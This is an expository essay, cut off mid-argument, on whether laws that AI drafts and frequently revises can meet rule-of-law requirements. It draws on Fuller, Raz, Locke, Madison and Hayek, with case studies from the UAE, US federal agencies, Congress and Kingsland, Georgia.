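# Can rules that AI writes and revises quickly satisfy the rule of law?

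## What the rule of law asks of rules

The rule of law is the ideal that those who hold power exercise it through known, settled rules that bind them as well as the people they govern. In 1689, John Locke contrasted government by "established standing Laws" with government by "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees". The main trouble with such decrees, whether harsh or mild, was that nobody could know them beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), "arbitrary" in this line of thought meant power exercised without notice by a ruler who works things out along the way. In 1944, the economist Friedrich Hayek similarly asked for rules "fixed and announced before-hand", so that people could foresee how the authorities would use force and plan their own affairs around it.

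Artificial intelligence could make legal rules less settled. A legislature usually needs months or years to change a statute, but an AI system can draft legal text in minutes, and some proposals would let such systems adjust rules continuously as new data arrive. Whether such rules can satisfy the rule of law depends on what it requires of rules, including how settled they must be.

The rule of law includes procedural requirements, such as the right to a hearing before an impartial tribunal that gives reasons. Some writers also include substantive requirements, above all human rights or private property, though this is much more controversial. But fast revision bears most directly on the form of the rules, and nearly all discussions of form start from the same list.

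### King Rex and the eight requirements

The list comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. He introduced it in *The Morality of Law* (1969; first edition 1964) through a story about an imaginary king called Rex, who comes to the throne wanting to reform the law but fails to make any law at all.

Rex begins by repealing all existing law. He means to write a new code but finds he has no talent for generalising, so he decides to judge each dispute as it comes up. After hundreds of judgments, nobody can find a pattern in them. Rex then takes lessons in generalising and writes a code, but he doesn't trust it and keeps it secret. When his subjects object, he offers to settle each year's disputes at the start of the next year. They answer that they need to know the rules before they act. Rex then publishes a code so obscure that even lawyers can't follow it. Experts clarify the wording,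 which reveals that the code contradicts itself throughout. Annoyed, Rex removes the contradictions but makes the demands impossible. For example, the new code gives subjects ten seconds to appear when he summons them, where the old one gave them ten days.

Rex's next failure matters most for rules that change fast. By the time the drafters have removed the impossible commands, the country has changed and the code no longer fits it, so Rex amends the code every day to catch up. INFLIBNET's *Lon L. Fuller*, a course text from an Indian network of university libraries, gives his subjects' complaint as "A law that changes every day is worse than no law". The story doesn't suggest that the amendments are bad. Each responds to a real change in circumstances, but together they make the code useless to the people living under it. Rex finally goes back to judging cases under his code, but his judgments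 have nothing to do with its text.

Each failure, turned round, gives a requirement. Fuller's name for the eight together was the internal morality of law.

1. Generality: government must act through general rules and not through one-off commands. A closing time for all shops passes; an act of the legislature that punishes one named person does not.
2. Publicity: those whom a rule binds must be able to find it. A parking ban with no sign and no entry in any public register fails.
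3. Prospectivity: a rule may apply only to conduct after its announcement. A fine for something that was lawful on the day fails.
4. Clarity: people must be able to understand the rule. A ban on "unsuitable goods", with no hint of what makes goods unsuitable, fails.
5. Consistency: rules must not contradict one another. A factory cannot keep its fire doors locked under one regulation and unlocked under another.
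6. Practicability: obedience must be possible. A duty to file a full tax return within one minute of the year's end fails.
7. Stability: rules must not change so often that people cannot plan by them. A building code with a new wall thickness every week fails anyone whose house takes a year to build.
8. Congruence: officials must apply the rule as published. If the sign gives a limit of 50 and the police fine drivers at 45, the sign is not the rule.

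The list is more than advice on how to get laws obeyed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, laws place demands on citizens and also instruct officials what to do when citizens fall short. Officials can follow those instructions perfectly well even when a rule is secret or retroactive. Publicity and prospectivity must therefore serve a further purpose, which is to put citizens on notice of what they may have to answer for. Similarly, a tax office computer can easily apply a rule that changed a second ago, but this leaves the taxpayer in roughly the position of Rex's subjects.

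Fuller concluded from the story that a complete failure on any one of the eight principles produces something that doesn't deserve to be called law at all. He based this on an idea of reciprocity, in which the government asks people to follow its rules and in return assures them that it will judge them by those rules. If the assurance is empty, people have much less reason to follow the rules. The legal scholar Stanley Greenstein, in Verfassungsblog's *Artificial Intelligence, Human Flourishing and the Rule of Law* (2022), reports a related reading by the Cambridge legal philosopher Nigel Simmonds. In Simmonds's reading, the eight principles commit the law to a view of the human being as a "rational purposive agent", someone who can use rules to guide their own actions, rather than a tool for others to manipulate.

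### Stability, the hardest of the eight to pin down

Stability differs from the other requirements on the list because everybody agrees that some change in the law is necessary, while nobody defends a little secrecy or contradiction as healthy in itself. Fuller's test therefore depends on how changes affect people rather than on how many there are. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008), a summary, describes the failure as changes so frequent that "the subject cannot orient his action by them". The acceptable pace of change thus depends on the action. Someone parking a car needs the rule to hold for an afternoon, while someone taking out a thirty-year mortgage needs the rules to hold for much longer.

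Clarity and publicity cannot make up for missing stability. As *in the long run who cares about the certainty of law* (2011) explains, a written rule may be certain in that everybody can read it and knows what it means today, but the legislature may replace it tomorrow with another rule that is just as certain. Such a system offers what the paper calls "short-run certainty". The faster the law-making, the less anyone can count on the present text to last. An AI drafting tool could improve the wording of every rule and still make the law less stable by speeding up revision.

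Fuller linked frequent change to retroactive law. A retroactive law changes the legal effect of something people have already done. *The Civil Ex Post Facto Clause* gives a hypothetical in which members of Congress friendly to the oil industry respond to an explosion by passing a bill that caps liability, effective from the day before the explosion. In 1927, Bryant Smith listed terms that judges and commentators had used for laws of this kind, including "absolute injustice" and "monstrous".

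Fuller's objection to retroactive laws is that people have acted on the law as it stood, and the later change ruins what they did or leaves them worse off for it. But a law that applies only to future conduct can do the same damage if it comes without fair warning. Suppose a plumber borrows money in March to buy a diesel van, having checked that diesels may enter the city. In April the city bans them from the first of May. The ban is prospective, so nobody will fine the plumber for driving in March, but it removes most of the reason for a loan the plumber has already taken out. Lawyers use the term reliance for making plans or spending money in the expectation that a rule will stay as it is. Retroactive laws and sudden laws both defeat reliance, and Fuller traced both to the same vice, inconstancy in the legislature.

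Fuller found support in James Madison's defense of the clauses of the United States Constitution that forbid retroactive criminal laws and laws impairing contracts. Madison wrote that Americans were "weary of the fluctuating policy" of their governments, and Fuller noticed that this is really a complaint about laws that change too often.

Frequent changes and retroactive rules cause related but different harms. The plumber can at least sell the van before May, but nobody can prepare for a rule backdated to yesterday. When rules keep changing, though, everyone learns that relying on the present rule is foolish, including people whom no change has yet hurt. A single retroactive rule may not have that effect.

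Unstable law does much the same harm as retroactive law, which constitutions forbid in some cases, but Fuller thought stability the least suitable of his eight principles for a constitutional rule. A constitution can require that a statute be published before it takes effect, and a court can check whether it was. A rule on stability would have to set a numerical limit on change. Fuller found it hard to imagine constitution-makers unwise enough to decree, for example, that no law may change more than once a year. Such a rule would stop a parliament from correcting a misprint in an act it had already amended that year, but would let it rewrite the entire tax code annually.

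If constitutions mostly leave stability out, it has to come from somewhere else. Much of it has probably come from the slowness of lawmaking, with its committees, readings, negotiations and limited parliamentary hours. Lawmakers did not have to promise restraint when a law took a year to draft and pass. This is an inference and not Fuller's own point, but it explains why quick drafting, which weakens this unwritten safeguard, is a legal question as well as a matter of efficiency.

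The difficulty of choosing a number reflects Fuller's view that nearly the whole list belongs to a morality of aspiration rather than a morality of duty. The first chapter of *The Morality of Law* explains that duty covers the basic demands of living together, which one either meets or does not, while aspiration aims at excellence and comes in degrees. Borrowing from Adam Smith, Fuller compared duties to the rules of grammar and aspiration to what critics say about fine writing, which gives a general idea of perfection but no sure directions for reaching it.

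The eight requirements are mostly aspirations, which law can meet to different degrees. A law can be more or less clear, and a body of rules more or less stable. Publicity is the main exception, because a formal rule can state what counts as publishing. Even the requirement that laws be prospective can be relaxed. In 2003 New Zealand's parliament changed its rules on vacant seats retrospectively so that a member, Harry Duynhoven, could keep his. One may dislike the change, but it did not bring down New Zealand's legal order.

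If stability is a matter of degree, a government can always say that its rules are stable enough. But Fuller argued, about morality in general, that we can recognise what is plainly bad without first agreeing on what would be perfect. For example, we know that a carpenter who asks for a hammer doesn't want a rope, even if we don't know what he is building. Common sense is more reliable for judging a ninety per cent departure from perfection than a five per cent one. By that reasoning, Rex's daily amendments are clearly too frequent, and the hard cases are rules amended at intervals somewhere between a day and a decade.

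Fuller thought that rules can be too stable as well as too changeable. He described the balance between "supporting structure and adaptive fluidity" as a pervasive problem of social design, in economics and science as well as in law. Without respect for property and contract, for example, traders would not know what they had to offer or what they could count on getting. But if property and contract become too rigid, vested interests block better uses of the same resources. Defenders of fast-changing rules can fairly quote Fuller on this, as long as they also acknowledge the need for stable structure.

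### Raz and the sharp knife

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, gave the main rival account in a 1977 essay, *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue*. Raz asked for many of the same things as Fuller, including open, clear, prospective and fairly stable laws, but didn't think these requirements amounted to a morality. He derived them from the idea that law must be able to guide people's conduct. He compared them to the sharpness of a knife, which makes it a better knife whether a cook or a murderer uses it. H. L. A. Hart, Fuller's leading opponent, had already objected more harshly that if working efficiently toward a purpose counts as a morality, poisoning must have an internal morality too.

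For Raz, then, meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee justice. He calls the rule of law "just one of the virtues which a legal system may possess", a phrase cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If it also included democracy and human rights, he argues, it would become a complete social philosophy and serve no separate purpose. The British judge Tom Bingham disagreed. He refused to say that a state which savagely persecutes part of its people observes the rule of law, even if duly enacted laws set out the details of the persecution.

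Fuller took a middle position. He thought legality and justice tend to go together in practice because governments feel "a certain hesitancy about writing cruelties" into public, general law. Critics cite the slave laws of the American South and the laws of apartheid, which show that oppressive laws can be carefully drafted and administered in an orderly way. Those examples are hard to dismiss, so it seems safer to assume that a rule could pass all eight tests and still be wicked.

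The quarrel matters somewhat for rules that change quickly. On Fuller's account, a government that keeps changing its rules breaks faith with the people subject to them. On Raz's, it makes the law a less effective instrument, which he accepted other goals may sometimes justify. But both count stability among the requirements of the rule of law, and Raz gave two reasons for it. First, when laws change often, people struggle to find out what the law is and fear that it has changed since they last checked. Second, people need to know the law to make long-term plans as well as immediate decisions. A firm considering an investment with a ten-year return, for example, wants to know at least the outline of tax and company law over those years.

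The first of these problems looks solvable with technology, since a phone can always show the latest version of the rules. The second is harder, because a firm cannot look up the rules of 2036 if a machine has not yet written them.

Raz also pointed out that no legal system consists of general rules alone, which is the best basis in the older theory for accepting fast-changing rules. Legal systems also include particular orders, as when a police officer waves a driver through a junction or a licensing board grants one bar a late licence and refuses another. These orders come and go by the hour, and nobody could plan a life around any one of them. Taken literally, the demand for generality and stability would rule them all out, which would be absurd.

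Raz's solution was to let particular orders change as fast as they need to, provided that open and relatively stable general rules guide the making of them. These rules establish who has the power to give an order and how to use it. A driver cannot predict which way a traffic officer will point, but can know that the officer has authority to direct traffic and no authority to order the driver to wash the police car. The general rules limit how surprising the orders can be. A rule that changes quickly can therefore be compatible with the rule of law if a more stable rule governs it. This leaves open how much the more stable rule has to settle, but a rule consisting only of "the officer shall do what is best" would hardly count.

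### Three kinds of changing rule

The phrase "rules that AI revises quickly" can mean at least three different things, and an argument against one may not apply to another.

An AI-drafted amendment is a change to a rule that an AI system proposes or writes and a human authority enacts. For example, a system that monitors a country's food regulations might find that the labelling rules rely on an outdated list of allergens and draft a new clause, which the minister signs and the official gazette prints. The result is ordinary law. It can be general, public, clear and prospective, perhaps more so than a clause written by a tired official. The danger is Rex's seventh failure, in which each amendment makes sense but nobody can follow them all together. It is also less clear that a minister who can read four drafts a year before signing them could still do so with four hundred a week.

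A dynamic rule, by contrast, has a fixed formula whose output changes automatically when stated conditions change. Tax bands that rise with inflation are a familiar example. Suppose a statute taxes income above 40,000 at a higher rate, and provides that each year's threshold equals the previous one multiplied by one plus the inflation rate. The threshold rises to 42,000 after a year of 5 per cent inflation, and to 43,260 after a further year at 3 per cent, without the legislature amending the text.

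A dynamic rule has a stable formula, but the number it produces changes. For tax bands this is mostly harmless, even helpful, because the threshold keeps its real value and people learn the new figure once a year. But a formula with forty inputs that recalculates every hour also has a fixed text, and a person subject to it could read every word and still not know tonight what it will require tomorrow morning. A dynamic rule should therefore be judged by whether people can understand the formula, find its current output and roughly predict how that output will change.

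The micro-directive departs furthest from ordinary law. It is a specific command that a machine derives from a general legislative goal and gives to a person for their current situation. A legislature can now set a precise rule, such as a speed limit of 80 kilometres an hour, or a broad standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", which drivers and courts must interpret. With micro-directives, the legislature would state only the goal, such as fewer deaths without too much delay, and a machine would tell a particular driver to stay under 64 kilometres an hour on a given stretch of road while it rains. The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett have argued that such commands could combine the certainty of a rule with a standard's ability to fit the circumstances.

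Here the problems start with generality and publicity, before stability becomes an issue. The driver gets a command, but there may be no general rule behind it that the driver could have read beforehand, only a goal and a model. Raz's defence of particular orders may apply if general rules limit such commands. The police officer at the junction works under rules of that kind, while a machine told only to reduce deaths has very little to constrain it. Congruence is also hard to assess, because if the application is the only rule, there is no published rule to compare it with. Fuller might have placed the whole arrangement outside law, as what he called managerial direction, in which a superior instructs a subordinate in order to get a job done.

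The revision interval, the time between one version of a rule and the next, also means something different in each case. For amendments it is the gap between enactments, which a parliament could lengthen by batching them. For a dynamic rule it is the gap between outputs, which the formula can fix at a year or an hour. A micro-directive barely has a revision interval, since every command is new. The three can also occur together. If an AI system drafts amendments to a dynamic rule's formula, both the number and the method that produces it change, and a taxpayer who had learned the old formula has to learn the new one.

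## How governments use AI to write and revise rules today

Governments already enact rules that AI systems have drafted. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), an investigation by Steven Hsieh, reports that the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed one of the first known AI-written ordinances in 2023, and that by 2025 more than 40 per cent of public-sector employees in the United States used tools such as ChatGPT at work. But that percentage includes people who only ask a chatbot to tidy up an email, and few officials disclose using one to write a law. Most of the public evidence comes from an ambitious government programme in the Gulf, reporting from Washington, and the chat history of a city manager in Georgia.

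### The United Arab Emirates' plan

In April 2025 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build an AI system for making and revising laws. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the system would track the daily impact of laws on people and the economy and "regularly suggest updates to our legislation". In the official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the government said it expected "living, responsive regulations" and a legislative process up to 70 per cent faster. At that speed, a law that now takes ten months from research to enactment would take three. The figure is a target rather than a measured result, since the Cabinet gave it on the day it approved the project.

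A fuller design followed in January 2026, when the government launched a white paper at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Cabinet's General Secretariat developed it with Presight, an AI company, and the consultancy PwC. Two accounts describe the design, the government's own in UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) and a law firm's in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*. It works roughly as a loop:

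1. The government puts all the country's legislation, regulations and case law into a "unified regulatory digital twin", a machine-readable copy that stays up to date. Users can ask which laws apply to a situation, or how a proposed law would interact with existing ones. The system also searches the whole body of law for gaps, conflicts and redundancies.
2. Once a law is in force, the system monitors its effects in real time and compares them with defined measures of success.
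3. AI drafts new text for review, within limits that people set. Policymakers who learn from the monitoring that a law is falling short can issue "targeted guidance" or make "local adjustments" to it.
4. A human decides. The white paper's name for this is Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop, and it means that AI assists legislators while people remain the decision-makers "at every critical point".

Suppose a licensing law is meant to let restaurants open within 30 days of applying, but data from one emirate show an average of 50 days, with most of the delay at the fire inspection. The system drafts a clause allowing provisional licences, and an official accepts or rejects the clause. An ordinary ministry might notice the problem only after a year of complaints and take another year to get an amendment passed.

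In this design, "local adjustments" could mean ordinary amendments to a few clauses, or a lighter procedure for changes that officials consider minor. Someone also has to decide which points are "critical". The fourth step is a real check if a minister approves every new text, but a much weaker one if the minister only approves a range within which the system may make adjustments.

The government has also adopted principles for the system, one of which puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law". That is the right order if people are to follow the rules, but it fits poorly with the 70 per cent promise of nine months earlier. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer in Pinsent Masons' Dubai office, expects the rules for businesses to change more often if the government carries out its plan.

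So far the project is mostly a plan. When officials briefed colleagues on it later in 2025, they presented its "vision and strategic objectives", according to UAE Legislation. In January 2026 the government was still developing the system, according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), an official account of the Davos session. PwC, which helped write the white paper, calls it a "road map" in *Designing AI-Enabled Regulation for the Governments of the Future*. In June 2026 the country created an authority for AI and data, whose functions include proposing legislation, Dubai Media Office announced. None of these documents mentions a law that has gone through all four steps.

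The first step, making laws machine-readable, is clearly feasible. The Australian state of New South Wales has a "Legislation Twin" that puts its laws into a single machine-readable system, according to the consultancy Deloitte. The system supports analysis and decision-making, which is far short of amending laws.

#### Ninety per cent in four years

Maryam Al Hammadi, the minister who heads the UAE Cabinet's General Secretariat, told the Davos forum that the country had changed 90 per cent of its laws in the past four years, according to Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026). The Cabinet's own account applies that figure only to federal legislation. Al Hammadi presented this overhaul as the reason for developing the AI system, so the system cannot have produced it.

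If each of those laws changed only once, the UAE revised between a fifth and a quarter of its federal legislation every year. The figure doesn't distinguish a corrected cross-reference from a rewritten company code, so it doesn't measure how much businesses had to relearn. But it shows that a determined government can revise nearly all its legislation in four years by conventional means. The UAE's Federal National Council can advise on bills but cannot block them, which removes a common source of delay. In a country like that, drafting and research probably take up a larger share of the time than in a country where bills mostly wait for votes, so AI would probably save a larger share.

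Al Hammadi insists that the programme stays within the rule of law and that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human". At Davos the minister also said that "at this stage" AI can advise while a human stays in command. The government hopes to have a model within two years that it can share with other countries.

### Federal agencies in the United States

American agencies write far more of the detailed rules that bind firms than Congress does. An agency usually publishes a proposed rule with its reasons, invites public comment, and then issues a final rule with the force of law. Writing and revising a complicated rule can take months or years.

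In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to do much of its regulation writing. ProPublica drew on department records and interviews with six staff members. The department had demonstrated the tool to more than 100 employees in December 2025, and the presenter said Gemini could handle 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. When the presenter entered keywords for a topic suggested by the audience, Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the only part that would be legally binding.

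The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a later meeting that it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule from Gemini. Zerzan wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations, in 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, Zerzan also said that the department didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one, and added, "We want good enough." Zerzan also said, "We're flooding the zone", which suggests that the volume of rules was part of the attraction.

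The 30-day target covered only the time before the review. Faster drafting does not shorten the review or the weeks allowed for public comment. According to a staff member briefed on it, the department had used AI on one rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, which was still unpublished. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a federal effort, and one thought the claim was largely marketing.

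Some of the department's rules keep aircraft in the air and stop gas pipelines from exploding, and people inside it worried about how AI drafts would be checked. The presenter seemed unconcerned about invented or mistaken text, because staff would proofread it. But the department had lost a net 4,000 or so of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking". Language models have improved a good deal since that demonstration and probably make fewer obvious errors, but they don't replace an engineer who knows why a rule about brake inspections has an odd exception.

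By September 2026 the practice had spread, or at least become harder to deny. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, writes that it is "no longer hypothetical" that American agencies use AI to write regulations. She adds that agencies don't acknowledge AI in specific rulemakings and that readers can't reliably detect it. As a result, anyone who wants to challenge such a rule in court has few facts to work with, and nobody outside the government can count AI-drafted rules or compare their error rate with that of other rules.

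Records of how an agency used AI to write a rule may also be incomplete. In August, the National Archives issued guidance that agencies' use of AI does not automatically create federal records, as Graham reported in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Agencies have to preserve some AI-related material, depending on the case, but the prompts used to write a given rule may well be lost.

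In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation, which called for using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. Under the proposal, AI would draft the documents and attorneys would edit them. Deleting a rule changes the law, and firms that have spent money to comply with it have to adjust. A programme on that scale would unsettle many rules at once, even if every deletion were sensible.

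### The queue at the House drafting office

In Congress, lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into statutory language. In August 2026, after speaking to eight officials with current or past dealings with the office, Politico reported that staffers and outside groups now send the office bills they wrote with Claude or ChatGPT. One person who has advised the office on the technology said it spends "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than it would spend writing the bill from scratch. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) presents this report alongside March testimony from Warren Burke, who heads the office.

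The office already had a heavy workload. In the 118th Congress, from 2023 to the start of 2025, it prepared 21,484 amendments and 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many bills as members introduced. Divided among the 78 attorneys Burke counted for the first session of the present Congress, that would be about 275 amendments and 390 bills each. The office has hired quickly, so its attorneys' average experience has fallen by 22 per cent since the 116th Congress, and 58 per cent of them have less than ten years' service.

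These figures mostly predate routine chatbot use in the House, so they show an office with little spare capacity, not one that AI has already overwhelmed. The claim about repair time comes from a single anonymous source, but it is plausible. A lawyer drafting from scratch first asks the sponsor what the bill should do and which parts of existing law it must change. A lawyer given a polished text has to check every definition and cross-reference, then ask the sponsor anyway, because the text may not reflect what the sponsor wanted.

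Some AI text goes unnoticed until it is public. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida used Claude for language in the annual defence bill. Her use of it became known because the chatbot's advice appeared in the public record along with the proposal.

### Kingsland, Georgia

The most detailed evidence about how an AI-drafted rule becomes law comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia. Hsieh, the Transformer reporter, sent more than 150 public records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions officials had used to write laws. Some refused, many were still searching, and a handful sent a few screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, sent everything, which came to 1,974 ChatGPT sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

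On 23 December 2025, after hearing talk of a possible data centre in the city, Spell found rules that another Georgia county, DeKalb, had been considering. Spell gave them to ChatGPT with the instruction "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute and went on to write and edit most of the final document, including its standards for water and noise. The council passed it on 9 March 2026 by three votes to none. Before the vote, one member praised the work and admitted they did not know who had put it together.

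News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* reports that the city's ordinance required a 500-foot distance from residential zones, limits on noise by day and night, and closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. But the ordinance let the city manager waive the cooling requirement. It also confined large data centres to light and "heavy industrial" zones, though Kingsland has no heavy industrial district, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). The city had not held the public hearing that Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, though Spell maintains that one may not have been necessary.

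Eleven days after the vote, a businessman, Kirk Tovey, asked the city to rezone 682 acres, part of which it would have to annex, for an industrial park that could hold data centres. In April an environmental group raised the missing hearing with Spell. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to the group, Spell asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". The commander of the nearby submarine base urged the city to wait, citing water supplies and the electricity grid, and Tovey withdrew the application on 4 May, hours before the planning board was due to consider it (The Current GA, 2026).

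By then the city had published a notice, eight weeks after adopting the ordinance, that proposed suspending it for 90 days and included an apology from Spell for an "unintentional procedural oversight". The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*.

The missing hearing was a human failure that could have happened without ChatGPT. The heavy industrial zone is closer to the kind of mistake to expect from AI drafting, since the text read well and nobody compared it with the city's own code. Spell used a free account without access to the strongest models. A better model would probably have caught the error, but only if someone had given it the whole code and asked it to check.

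Kingsland produced other rules faster. ChatGPT wrote an anti-discrimination policy from one prompt, and the city passed it four days later with only the contact details changed. It generated a policy on pregnant workers in about 15 seconds. These figures come from AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), which also reports that Kingsland has no documented policy on AI use and that nobody told the council about ChatGPT's role before it voted. In another session, Spell began with a draft on preventing backflow into the water supply. ChatGPT then suggested a full ordinance, next a resolution on fees, and finally a guide for staff, and Spell answered "yes" each time. The city approved the package two weeks later, almost unchanged. The city's water superintendent has since said that the package's $25 annual fee should have been a one-off charge.

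That fee is small, but residents would owe it every year because a chatbot's draft contained it and nobody corrected it. Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. Both statements may be true, since a reviewer can read a draft and find nothing to change.

Kingsland's records are public because Spell handed them over when other governments did not release theirs. Without comparable records from its neighbours, it would be unfair to call Kingsland unusually careless. WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026) reports that two commissioners in Fulton County, also in Georgia, argued in September 2026 about using AI to prepare legislation, after one commissioner said that AI tools had drafted some agenda items wholly or partly.

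### Which kinds of rule these are

No government in these cases lets an AI system change a binding rule without human enactment. The rules that took effect are all AI-drafted amendments or new rules, and a council enacted each one. The Department of Transportation's drafts and the House bills also require human enactment, since an agency head must issue the regulation and Congress must pass the statute.

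The UAE's system would also produce AI-drafted amendments if it works as the government describes. If a law instead set a formula that used the monitoring data, the result would be a dynamic rule, and "local adjustments" might then happen without anyone making a new decision. If the digital twin's answer to a person's question were binding on that person, it would be close to a micro-directive. This second possibility is plausible because the government intends to connect the twin to the mechanisms that enforce and apply the law, but nothing in its published plans gives the answers legal force.

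Simple machines already change binding rules without anyone enacting each change. On some English motorways, sensors detect slowing traffic and the signs above the lanes automatically show a lower speed limit, which drivers must obey. This dynamic rule rests on a regulation made by humans and uses no language model. It shows that governments will accept automatic changes to a number when the range is narrow and the sign is easy to see. None of the governments described here has allowed automatic changes to the text of a law.

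For now, human procedure still accounts for most of the revision interval. The data-centre ordinance took less than a minute to draft and 76 days to pass, while the anti-discrimination policy became law four days after the prompt. ChatGPT was quick both times, but the council took up one item sooner than the other. A council that wants to move faster can meet more often or ask fewer questions.

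## The case that constantly revised rules are not law

If governments removed the human delays, rules could change every week or every hour. According to a view that runs from John Locke to current legal scholarship on AI, people governed by such rules would not be living under law, however good each version was. The older writers were writing about kings, elected assemblies and planning boards, but much of what they wrote applies to machines.

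### Sudden thoughts and standing laws

Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that without a government, people judge their own disputes by an unwritten natural law, and passion or self-interest biases their judgment. They give power to a legislature to get standing rules "by which every one may know what is his". If the legislature then governs by decrees it makes up on the spot, they return to the uncertainty they wanted to escape.

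In fact they are worse off, because they have armed the ruler. Locke thought it safer to face the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men than that of one man who commands 100,000. Nobody can be sure that the commander's will is better than anyone else's, but his force is far greater.

Locke also expected standing laws to keep rulers "within their due bounds", and rapid revision could badly weaken that restraint. Suppose a statute gives a licensing office 30 days to answer an application, and the applicant may start trading if the office misses that deadline. On day 29 the office's drafting system detects a backlog and changes the limit to 60 days. The office has complied with the rule in force every day, but the rule never restrained it. Publishing every version doesn't help much if a government can rewrite a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

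Locke also held that a legislature may not transfer its power to anyone else, since the people authorised it "to make Laws, and not to make Legislators". Taken literally, this would forbid any machine from changing rules by itself, even once a decade. But it would also forbid American agencies from writing binding regulations under powers Congress gave them, as well as similar delegation in most modern governments. The case against constant revision is stronger if it rests on people's need to know the law and the need to restrain their rulers.

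### Madison on who profits

A century later, James Madison objected to the pace of change itself. "How can that be a rule," he asked in *The Federalist 62* in February 1788, "which is little known and less fixed?" (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but historians generally attribute it to Madison.) Madison was arguing for a Senate whose members would serve long terms. Every election in the American states replaced about half the representatives, and the new members brought new opinions, which led to new laws. He thought it little use for people to choose their lawmakers if nobody who knew today's law could guess tomorrow's.

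The essay makes two complaints, and AI affects them differently. Madison called the repealing and amending laws of his day "monuments of deficient wisdom", meaning that legislators kept making mistakes and having to correct them. A competent AI drafter might well reduce that problem. But Madison also objected to "a continual change even of good measures", and better drafting does not address that objection. A farmer who plants an orchard because of a subsidy gains little from repeated improvements to the subsidy before the trees bear fruit.

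Madison also noticed that some people profit from unstable laws. Each new regulation of commerce or taxes offers "a new harvest to those who watch the change" and can work out its consequences, though other people's labour produced it. Today a trading firm might use software to scan every revision within seconds and buy land before its owners hear that the planning rules have changed. The new rule would be public, in that anyone could have read it. Cheap AI assistants might give the landowners the same warning, although the firm would probably still have better software.

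### Hayek's signposts

In *The Road to Serfdom*, an attack on central economic planning, Friedrich Hayek (1944) compared general rules to the Highway Code, and planners' commands to "ordering people where to go". Drivers can use the Highway Code to get wherever they want, while people under orders serve the planners' purposes. The comparison fits micro-directives fairly well, though a machine that tells drivers only how fast to go still lets them choose their destination.

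Hayek also wanted legislators to make rules meant to last so long that nobody can tell which particular people will benefit, because legislators who can't identify the winners can't favour them. But a system that keeps adjusting a law's text to hit a target has to monitor the law's effects, and it records which firms gain and which lose. On Hayek's account, this data could make lawmaking less impartial, because whoever approves an adjustment knowingly chooses between those firms.

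Hayek took this argument too far when he concluded that any policy aimed directly at distributive justice must destroy the rule of law. Many countries redistribute income through published general laws that people can plan around. The worry about constant tuning doesn't depend on his conclusion. Officials who adjust a subsidy formula every week while watching who receives the money will find it hard to avoid playing favourites.

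Hayek's account also explains why a vote in parliament isn't enough to satisfy the rule of law. If a statute lets a board do what it pleases, everything the board does is legal, but the board is still not subject to the rule of law. A statute that let a machine issue whatever rules it calculated to be best would have the same defect.

### Kolt's argument about superhuman lawmakers

Noam Kolt, who teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, brings these concerns to AI. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, considers AI agents, meaning programs that pursue goals with little or no supervision, that have become generally better than people at intellectual work. If such agents write, interpret and enforce the law, Kolt sees four threats to the rule of law:

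- Stability: new rules may arrive so fast that people cannot know what the law is at a given time.
- Intelligibility: AI agents may write judicial opinions whose reasoning humans cannot follow.
- Possibility of compliance: the law may set standards of care that no human can meet, such as taking precautions against an unfathomable number of risks.
- Generality and publicity: rules that adapt in real time would lack both.

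Kolt criticizes the last group most severely, arguing that such rules "would cease to be law at all" and would amount to arbitrary power, which the rule of law exists to prevent. Kolt adds that such rules already govern some online communities of AI agents.

Kolt spends only a sentence or two on each threat and leaves some steps unstated. In full, the argument would run roughly as follows:

1. Law must be able to guide the people it binds.
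2. A rule can guide people only if they can find it, understand it and obey it, and can count on it for as long as their plans require.
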